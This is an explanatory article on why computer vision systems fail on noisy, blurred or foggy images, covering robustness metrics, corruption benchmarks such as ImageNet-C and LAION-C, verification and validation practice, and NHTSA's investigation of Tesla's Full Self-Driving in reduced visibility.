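# Why Vision Systems Fail on Noisy Images, and How Verification and Validation Should Test for It

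## What do nominal accuracy, robustness, verification and validation mean?

A computer vision system takes in camera images and identifies what they show, such as a pedestrian ahead, a stop sign or a tumour. Robustness is how well its outputs stay correct when noise, blur, fog, glare or a dirty lens makes the images worse. Verification and validation are the two kinds of check that engineers run before relying on such a system where a mistake can hurt someone. Robustness needs its own checks because neural networks still lose performance under difficult but natural imaging conditions, as Drenkow notes in *Causality Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2026).

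Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, ran a person detector on clear pictures and then on the same pictures with moderate haze or blur added. In the worst cases, the detector's score for a person fell so far that an operator would have had to accept between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as many false alarms per image to keep detecting that person. The researchers picked these pictures for the size of the drop, so they show how bad the failure can be, not how common it is. The paper also reports catastrophic drops after changes that a human viewer can barely perceive. Testing on the clear pictures alone would not have revealed any of these drops.

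### What a vision model puts out, and how testers score it

Most current vision models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, engineers feed the network images with known answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's answers come close to the labels. The engineers then test it on held-out images, which come from the same collection but were not used in training. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training set, but it can't reveal a weakness to fog if the collection contains no fog. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical assumption of machine learning that training and test data share one distribution, which implies that the model will work under the conditions it was trained in. Real applications often violate this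 assumption.

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows and labels the whole image with the highest-scoring class. An object detector must also find the objects in the image. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) represents the detector's output for one object as a pair ⟨c, p⟩, where c is the class and p is a box, given by the coordinates of a corner, a width and a height. The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards every box that scores below a threshold.

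Choosing that threshold means trading false detections against missed objects. A low threshold keeps faint pedestrians but also shadows and litter bins, and braking for a litter bin can be dangerous too. Raising the threshold removes some of these false detections but misses more faint pedestrians. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of them correct. Recall is 81% and precision is 90%. In fog, it might draw 42 boxes, 40 of them correct. Precision would rise to about 95% while recall fell to 40%, so precision alone would not show that the detector was missing more pedestrians.

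Real detectors show something of this pattern, and their typical error in fog is to miss a target. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, reports that fog reduces the contrast between target and background until detections fall below the confidence threshold and disappear. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also did not find that a large rise in false detections was the main failure.

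To avoid tying the score to one threshold, testers vary the threshold across its range, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. This area is the average precision (AP), and its mean over all classes is mAP. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Requiring 50% overlap is lenient, while requiring 95% is strict. In the drone tests with synthetic fog, dense fog lowered the scores that include strict overlap requirements more than it lowered the lenient scores, which suggests that the remaining boxes were also less accurately placed.

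### Four measures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C test set, sets out the main measures for classifiers side by side. Here f is the model, x is an image, y is its correct label and P is the probability over images from the same source as the training set.

Nominal accuracy: P(f(x) = y)

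This is the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right, the figure that developers usually quote.

Corruption robustness: E over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here c is a corruption, a change that lowers image quality without changing the correct answer. The tester applies each corruption in a stated set to every image, measures the accuracy under each, and takes the average (E, for expected value). The weights in that average can change the result considerably. Take a model with 95% accuracy under noise, 90% under blur and 40% under fog. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 75%. If noise makes up 90% of the degraded images in service, blur 9% and fog 1%, it is 94%. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the weights as an approximation to real-world frequency, but Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, point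 out that the metrics in actual use treat all conditions as equally likely. Both averages obscure the 40% accuracy under fog, so for a safety decision the accuracy under each corruption must be reported alongside the average.

Worst-case robustness: the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

The symbol δ stands for a change added to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ for its size and b for a small limit on that size. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this adversarial robustness because an attacker would look for the δ that does the most harm. Read literally, their formula adds the same δ to every image. The more usual, stricter version picks the most harmful δ for each image separately and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. The two versions can give very different results. If there are two test images and two permitted changes,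 and the first change makes the model misclassify only the first image and the second only the second, the literal formula gives 50% and the stricter version gives zero.

Worst-case robustness can also be defined by the smallest change to an image that alters the model's output. Pettersen and Zhu, who trace this definition to work from 2016, describe the result as a safe zone around each image. They doubt that it helps with weather, since the changes an attacker computes do not look like fog or rain. Drenkow and colleagues add that ordinary corruptions, such as salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), often far exceed the size limits in these definitions. A model could therefore handle every change within a small limit perfectly and still fail in fog. Nor does a high average score over fog, noise and blur guarantee a correct output for any single image.

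Prediction stability: P(f(c(x)) = f(x))

This formula no longer contains the correct label y. Stability is the share of images on which the model gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. A pedestrian classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" has a stability of 100%. A more realistic model might mistake a roadside statue for a pedestrian in both sunshine and drizzle, and that would also count as stable. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the measure for slight changes, and count how often the answer changes along a sequence of nearly identical frames.

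Stability is still useful because measuring it doesn't require labeled images. Together with nominal accuracy, it also limits how much accuracy can change under the corruption. If a model is right on 90% of clear images and keeps its answer on 95% of them in drizzle, its accuracy in drizzle must be between 85% and 95%. Measuring a detector's stability requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Pettersen and Zhu require the classes to match and the two boxes to overlap by more than a set tolerance.

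The other measures also apply to detectors, with recall or AP replacing the simple probability. Pettersen and Zhu object that mAP fails to capture robustness, which is true when mAP is measured on clear images. On foggy images, mAP measures corruption robustness at one density of fog, but it doesn't show the density at which the detector starts to fail.

### Kinds of bad image

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four sources of image degradation: the environment, the sensor and its optics, the processing and compression of the image, and its transfer through the rest of the system.

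Sensor noise is random error in the pixel values. Hendrycks and Dietterich give three sources: low light, the fact that light arrives in discrete units, and bit errors in the data. Blur spreads each point of the scene over its neighbours, and similar-looking blurs can have unrelated causes. Blur from an out-of-focus lens depends on distance, while blur from a moving camera depends on the motion and the shutter time. Smoothing software often blurs the whole frame evenly. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another. Compression discards detail to save space and leaves artefacts, such as those of the JPEG format.

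Weather affects light before it reaches the camera, and fog degrades distant objects more than near ones. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, expresses the severity of fog as visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its clear-air contrast. Visibility in its densest fog is 50 metres. Contrast decays exponentially with distance in the model, so an object at 25 metres in that fog keeps about 22%. A severity in metres has a meaning outside the test, but many benchmarks number their severities from 1 to 5, and Becker and colleagues show that level 3 of one corruption may be far stronger than level 3 of another. Corruptions can also occur together. Drenkow gives the example of wrong exposure, which may come with low contrast and noise.

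Unlike all of these, a deliberate attack is designed to mislead the model. The attacker computes the change or designs a patch to stick on an object, whereas fog is the same regardless of the model.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Houben and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that encounters a carnival or a cycling competition. Such inputs are dangerous even when the image has no defects, because classifiers often give confident answers to them.

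A snow-covered stop sign can be both a corruption and out-of-distribution, though papers differ on how to classify snow. Drenkow and colleagues, who use street signs as their example, would call snow a corruption if it belongs to the world that the developers assumed, however rarely it falls there. If the developers assumed a world without snow, it would be a distribution shift, a true change in the source of the images. Houben and colleagues list changing weather among the ordinary causes of shift. The sign is a corruption if the correct answer is still "stop sign", which holds while a careful driver can recognise the octagon under the snow. It is out-of-distribution if the training set had few or no such signs. Once the snow hides the outline as well, the image no longer contains enough information to identify the sign, and better perception of that image cannot recover it. The car would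 need a map or would have to slow down.

### Verification and validation

Engineers used the terms verification and validation long before neural networks. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, follows international standards in defining verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system has fulfilled its specified requirements, or in short, that the system was built right. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as the activities that give confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use in the intended operational environment, or in short, that the right system was built. The current standard for the two processes, from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2024), keeps this distinction. Verification checks whether a system conforms to its requirements, and validation checks whether it satisfies its intended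 use and the user's needs.

For example, the written requirement for a small driverless shuttle's detector might be to find 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres on daytime street images. The detector passes verification by finding 96% on held-out images of this kind. But the shuttle's route runs along a river where fog lies on autumn mornings, and the detector fails validation because it misses people there. The fault is in the requirements, which don't mention fog, so testing on more images of the same kind would not have revealed it. Someone could have found it before the team trained anything by comparing the requirements with the route's weather records, which is why validation covers the requirements as well as the finished product.

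"Validation" and "verification" cause confusion because machine learning researchers also use them in other senses. A "validation set" is a set of images that developers use to compare versions of a model while building it, and a good score on it does not validate the system in the engineering sense. Researchers also often use "verifying" a neural network to mean proving something mathematically about its outputs, which is only one possible form of evidence that a requirement holds.

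### The operational design domain

Validation needs a stated set of conditions, because testing against "real conditions" in general would never end. For driving systems, this set is called the operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats the definition from the motor industry's standard J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day. The glossary entry *operational design domain*, from another standard, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads.

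An ODD determines which corruptions a test must include. If the shuttle's ODD covers fog down to a visibility of 100 metres, the requirements must state what the detector has to achieve at 100 metres. The operator may instead exclude fog from the ODD, unless the system is level 5, meaning it can drive everywhere. A level 5 system's ODD is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the standard for writing ODDs.

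A system must still recognise the conditions it is not allowed to operate in. University of York guidance on arguing that an autonomous vehicle is safe requires the vehicle to operate safely within its defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by handing control to a human driver or otherwise minimising the risk. A shuttle that may not drive in fog must therefore recognise fog before its detector starts to miss people. The margin for doing so may be small, since in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* the lightest fog tested caused the steepest single drop in performance, about a third of the total loss.

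## How much do vision models lose on degraded images, and have newer models closed the gap?

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of image classifiers on ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption test. ResNet-50, a standard design from the mid-2010s, classified 80% of clean images and 46% of corrupted ones correctly. BEiTv2-L, a much larger network from 2022, scored 87% and 78%. Newer classifiers have closed most of the gap on this test. It is less clear whether they have done so elsewhere, because they have probably seen ImageNet-C's corruptions in their training images, and in another test recent vision-language models still lose around 30 percentage points under the most harmful changes.

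### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise; blur from defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom; snow, frost, fog and changed brightness; and changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, they also varied the corruption within a severity, for example by drawing a different fog cloud for each image. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how well a model performs on corruptions it has not seen before.

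Raw error rates under different corruptions are hard to combine, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a fixed baseline, the early deep network AlexNet. For each corruption c:

Corruption error (CE) = the model's error rates under c, summed over the five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates under c, summed over the same severities

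The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, usually given in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 23.9%, a 45% reduction. On corrupted images the reduction was only about 23%, with mCE falling from 100 to 76.7. The improvement also varied by type of corruption. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness, 66% under fog, and 89% under frosted-glass blur. Choosing the network with higher clean-image accuracy would not always have given the more robust one. In the same comparison, SqueezeNet was slightly better than AlexNet on clean images but worse on corrupted ones, with a third more errors under JPEG compression.

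An mCE below 100 doesn't show that a model degrades more gracefully than AlexNet, because a model that starts with fewer errors can lose just as much and still end up ahead. A second score removes the head start:

Relative CE = the model's error rates under c, each minus its clean error rate, summed over the severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change on this relative measure from AlexNet to ResNet, and their plotted values suggest a slight decline. Several years of work on network design had raised accuracy on corrupted images mainly by raising accuracy on all images.

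The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Here is an invented case with a single corruption, its five severities already averaged:

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Model B | 30% | 55% | 68.75% | 62.5% |

A has the lower corruption error (50 ÷ 80 against 55 ÷ 80). B has the smaller relative loss, because its error rises by 25 points while A's and the baseline's each rise by 40. A is still the better choice on accuracy, because it makes fewer errors in both conditions. The relative score is useful for judging how far a clean test result can mislead. A's error rate in bad conditions is five times its clean rate, while B's is less than twice its clean rate, so a project that tested only on clean images would underestimate A's errors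 by much more.

As with prediction stability, a good relative score can also come from a model that ignores its images.

### Detectors and segmentation models in 2019

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection: Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the corruption test from classifying whole photographs to detecting objects, a task closer to driving. The benchmark has a fixed set of datasets, corruptions, metrics and models, and was released with software that can corrupt any image. Anyone with a detector and labelled street scenes can use the software to run the test, and other groups have since used the code for their own benchmarks. The 2018 tests of person detection had already shown severe losses under haze and blur.

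*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) tested models that assign a class such as road or person to every pixel. Applying 19 corruptions to three datasets gave almost 400,000 test images. The score is the intersection over union of the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the strongest version of the paper's main model scored 78.6% on clean images, 64.1% in fog, 18.8% in snow and 14.9% under Gaussian noise. The noise figure covers only the three mildest of the five severities.

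Another network, GSCNN, had the best score of the twelve models in that comparison on clean images (80.9%) and in fog (67.9%), but the worst under Gaussian noise (5.5%). A single "robustness" figure would be little use to someone deciding whether to put GSCNN in a car, because the decision would depend on whether the car's camera is noisy.

Some of these losses may come from artificial noise. Kamann and Rother thought the ImageNet-C corruptions lacked realism and added their own, including a noise model that, like real cameras, puts more noise in dark pixels than in bright ones. Under this noise their main model scored 50.2%, more than three times its score under Gaussian noise. Blur simulated with optical design software lowered its score by about 2 points, compared with 18 for ordinary Gaussian blur. Results therefore depend heavily on how the corruption is simulated, though these differences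 don't measure realism alone, because the realistic and simple versions may not be equally strong.

Kamann and Rother also found that, within their main family of models, those that performed better on clean images were usually more robust too, contrary to the ImageNet-C result for classifiers. In one exception, a component that an automatic search had selected for high performance on clean images made the model considerably worse on corrupted ones.

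### What larger models and more data have added

All of those results are from 2019 and concern networks that few people would choose today. On the same ImageNet-C test, Wang and colleagues give ResNet-50 an mCE of 68.0 and a relative score of 98.3. (Their copy of the network is more accurate on clean images than the 2019 one, which explains part of the difference from 76.7.) BEiTv2-L has an mCE of 28.6 and a relative score of 29.7. This time the relative score fell too, so better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the improvement. Under corruption, BEiTv2-L loses about 30% as much accuracy as AlexNet did. The gain is a little smaller on ImageNet-3DCC, a later test that uses the scene's three-dimensional layout to make fog and blur more realistic, where BEiTv2-L has a relative score of 40.6.

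Wang and colleagues doubt that larger networks explain the improvement. They plotted mCE against size for 35 networks and found that it falls steadily up to about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Beyond that, the gains are very small. Increasing ConvNeXt from 89 to 198 million parameters lowered its mCE from 47.1 to 47.0. BiT-152, with 937 million parameters, scored 58.9. A version of the same design with 26 million parameters scored better, at 52.8, after being trained to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation.

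"Very small" understates the effect of model size in some of their own results. Moving from the base Vision Transformer (87 million parameters) to the large one (304 million) cut mCE from 61.8 to 39.7 when both had trained on the same 21,000-class version of ImageNet. BEiTv2 improved from 37.5 to 28.6 with a similar increase in size. Size helps some model families a great deal and others hardly at all, so an engineer can't infer robustness from a parameter count.

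The amount of training data does not reliably predict robustness to degraded images either. Wang and colleagues compared Vision Transformers pretrained on two collections of web images, one with about 400 million images and the other with about two billion. The large model did better with the smaller collection (an mCE of 35.2 against 40.0), while the base model did slightly better with the larger collection.

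Their survey also found that many of the newer networks were worse calibrated than AlexNet on corrupted images, even though they got far more of the images right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the images for which it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. VOLO-D5 had the second-best mCE among the networks that trained only on standard ImageNet, but its calibration error was 2.3 times AlexNet's. A system that uses confidence to decide when to slow down or call for help may therefore get less reliable warnings from a more accurate classifier.

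### Do the old corruptions still test anything?

Training sets of billions of web images inevitably include blurry and noisy ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer measures what it was meant to, which is how well models handle unfamiliar corruptions. They searched LAION, a very large public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital effects. A model could therefore score well because it saw similar images in training, even if it can't handle new kinds of corruption.

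Their replacement uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and displaces the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters small patches of other photographs over it.
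- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five intensities. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, which makes it feasible for people. With 273 images per class, there are about 131,000 distorted images.

Li and colleagues give two measurements as evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. Models perform worse on them, and a standard statistical distance between sets of images, computed from the features that a neural network extracts, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The distance is better evidence than the worse performance, which proves little by itself because a distortion can be hard just by hiding the object. Li and colleagues also deliberately set the top intensity so that either people or a mid-sized network could only guess.

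Most of the degraded images still contain enough information to be classified. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on the exact distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. Because training on the distortions can raise a score this much, the argument about ImageNet-C is worth taking seriously.

If a car will drive in fog, engineers can legitimately train its detector on foggy images, because the project needs it to perform well in that fog. But an ImageNet-C score does not reliably predict how a model will behave under damage that neither the test nor the training data contained, such as a cracked lens or a failing sensor.

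Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to pick one of 16 icons, with a small bonus for high accuracy. The practice rounds used other distortions, so the test distortions were new to people too. The best model averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best human observers and 47.0% for the average observer. In comparisons from only a few years earlier, people had done far better than models.

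The table shows percent accuracy for each distortion, averaged over intensities. The model column shows the highest score among the 18 models that Li and colleagues list individually.

| Distortion | Best model | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
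| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |

The models' lead comes from the bottom three rows, where EVA-G, the top model overall, averages 77% and the best humans average 47%. On the mosaic, glitched and vertical lines distortions, EVA-G averages 58%, compared with 64% for the best humans and 55% for the average human. Humans could easily have come out ahead on a different set of six distortions.

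Stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the intensity. Li and colleagues think the models sometimes succeed on these images by using the remaining background, which helps on a test but would work poorly for finding a pedestrian in an unexpected place. They also compared which images people and models got wrong, on a scale where 1 means the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Agreement stayed below about 0.45, so a model that matches people's average accuracy may still fail on images that people get right.

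Spending 2.5 seconds with a still picture is also unlike driving, where a person watches a scene move and can look again. "Matches or beats the best humans" is a fair description of this experiment, but I would not apply it to a driver in fog.

### How far the two papers conflict

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have made real progress on unexpected input, while Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and datasets add too little robustness for the resources they require. Both can be right, since a field can make large gains inefficiently. Wang and colleagues also share the worry about web data, and warn that models may score well because their training data included similar corruptions.

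LAION-C provides evidence on this that the survey lacked. ResNet-50 scores 19.9% on it and EVA-G scores 67.5%, a much wider gap than on clean images. Such a large lead on mosaics and glitches suggests that familiarity with blur and fog doesn't fully explain the newer models' ImageNet-C scores.

The LAION-C results support the survey's doubts about data. The best LAION-trained model in the table reaches 57.3%, ten points behind EVA-G. A base-size Vision Transformer trained on LAION scores 36.4%, while one trained on the much smaller 21,000-class ImageNet scores 47.1%, although the two models also use different patch sizes.

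The new distortions may be partly familiar to the strongest models. Li and colleagues suggest that these models cope with covered objects because of masked image modelling, a training method in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. If so, stickers and geometric shapes resemble a task the models were trained on extensively, and their large lead on those two distortions is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks.

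### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models from four families, all with openly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities each and 7 changes with no severity levels, such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in total. Their main results cover nine of the models.

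On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, 64% to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one percentage point, depending on the model. But mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than most corruptions did at their highest severity, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Every model lost between 26 and 34 points under its most harmful setting. The most harmful corruptions were elastic stretching and enlarging the image by interpolation, both of which disturb the positions of edges and shapes. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is the way these models cut an image into patches before processing it, but they did not test that explanation.

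They conclude that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly. This may be partly due to the mismatch between severity levels that Becker and colleagues describe. Mild glass blur also did more harm than medium, and medium more than severe. Slight scrambling may really be harder for the models, or the settings may not be in order of strength in the respect that affects them. Either way, a test that tried only the highest severity, on the assumption that everything milder is safe, would have missed the greater harm at milder settings.

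The figures for flips and colour inversion need more caution. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. But inversion changes the correct answer to a question about a car's colour, and a left-right flip changes the answer to one about which object is on the left. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so it may mark some accurate descriptions of the altered picture as errors.

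Unlike classifiers, vision-language models can often guess the answer from the question alone, so their accuracy can hold up on degraded images because they barely use them. When Saxena and colleagues removed the image, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. One of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images, on average, than with clean ones. To correct for this, they divide the loss under a corruption by the loss from having no image. By that measure, the strongest enlargement on MMBench removed 66% of the benefit of seeing the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes the same no-image control in its tests of a system built on the language model GLM-5.3. However, its corruption tests use MMMU-Pro, so small losses there would be weak evidence of robust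 vision.

Model size again did not reliably predict robustness. On MMBench, the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both failed severely, losing more than a tenth of their clean accuracy, in 3.8% of the settings.

Cars, drones and phones often need smaller or compressed models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 500-million-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter model whose parameters had been rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Both models handled 100 images correctly, but each got three wrong once the images were blurred. In further runs, the 4-bit rounding accounted for 3 points of added sensitivity to blur. Each result rests on three images in a hundred, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. The two main models also differ in size, precision and design, so the experiment doesn't show how much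 accuracy is lost to compression. It does give a reason to test the compressed version that will run in the vehicle.

### The newest models

There is less evidence on the large commercial models. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested three of them and four open models under blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping. On school chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1% to an average of 80.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 58.0% to 53.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 58.5% to 43.6%.

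The last figure, a 15-point drop, should carry little weight until someone explains two other results for the same Claude model. On a harder chemistry set, it scored 0% with clean images and 13.6% after the testers had cut away parts of them. It also did better on the school questions with parts of the image missing (68.7%) than with the whole image. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation, noting that the zero recurred in repeated runs. But a fault in how the test reads the model's answers would also recur, and removing information from an image is not a plausible way to improve answers to chemistry questions.

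*Geometric Parrots* (October 2026) covers more recent models. It adds increasing amounts of visual noise to the images in a test of spatial and physical reasoning and compares each model's accuracy on the same images. The table shows percent accuracy without noise and at the strongest of three noise levels.

| Model | No noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
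| Grok 4.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Inkling | 38.7 | 34.4 |

The average loss is under 3 points, far less than the 2019 segmentation models lost under noise, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. Accuracy on clean images still doesn't predict robustness. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 are less than 2 points apart on clean images but almost 8 points apart on the noisiest ones.

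Many of these models get at least half the questions wrong even on clean images, so they have less accuracy to lose to noise. Noise is also among the changes that most of the open models in VLM-RobustBench tolerated fairly well. The small losses in this table therefore don't show how much accuracy the same ten models would lose to frosted glass, fog or bad resizing.

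## What has happened when deployed systems met poor images?

Benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model loses on poor images, but not the consequences when the model is driving a car or screening patients. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's driving software failed to detect that its cameras' view had degraded and kept driving. In Thai clinics, by contrast, Google's eye-screening software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, so some patients had to wait or travel for a result.

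### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. This is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system can still be trusted.

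The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

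On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and the agency is reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have the system, up from 2,410,002 in 2024. The new figure also includes the 2025 and 2026 model years.

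In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Missed objects were also the typical error in the drone tests in fog.

NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect since the case began. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". Since March 2026, it has been the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer wording, Tesla's system could be defective for not detecting that dust had degraded its view, even if no camera system could have seen through the dust. Tesla could also fix the alleged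 defect by making the monitor warn drivers earlier, without improving detection in fog.

Tesla has already changed the monitor. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it filed a report on the fatal crash of the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected at most three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

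### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026) contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla, several of them for the evidence that a robustness test would have produced before release.

In Request 8, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and at which it can classify one, both in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Detecting an object means registering that something is there, and classifying it means identifying it as, say, a truck or a shadow. For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA wants the distances tied to a physical quantity such as visibility range or fog density.

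Detection distances are more useful here than an accuracy percentage because they can be compared with a car's stopping distance. Tesla has published no such distances, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a system detects a stationary car at 150 metres in clear air and at 60 metres in fog. At 105 km/h, the approaching car covers 29 metres a second, so the system has about five seconds to act in clear air and two in fog. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 60 metres, which in fog would leave no time for the driver or the software to react.

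NHTSA also asks how accurately FSD measures the relative speed of other objects in each condition. Radar measures this directly, while a camera-based system has to estimate it from how the image changes. If Tesla has not measured any of these quantities, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and why. Such an answer would suggest that nobody had measured the system's limits in fog before customers used it there.

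In Request 7, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the monitor takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. Tesla must also list the conditions that the monitor cannot recognise. The monitor's detection rate alone would not show whether drivers are warned in time, because a monitor could recognise every fog bank and still alert the driver only one second before impact.

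In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks what studies or tests supported that decision.

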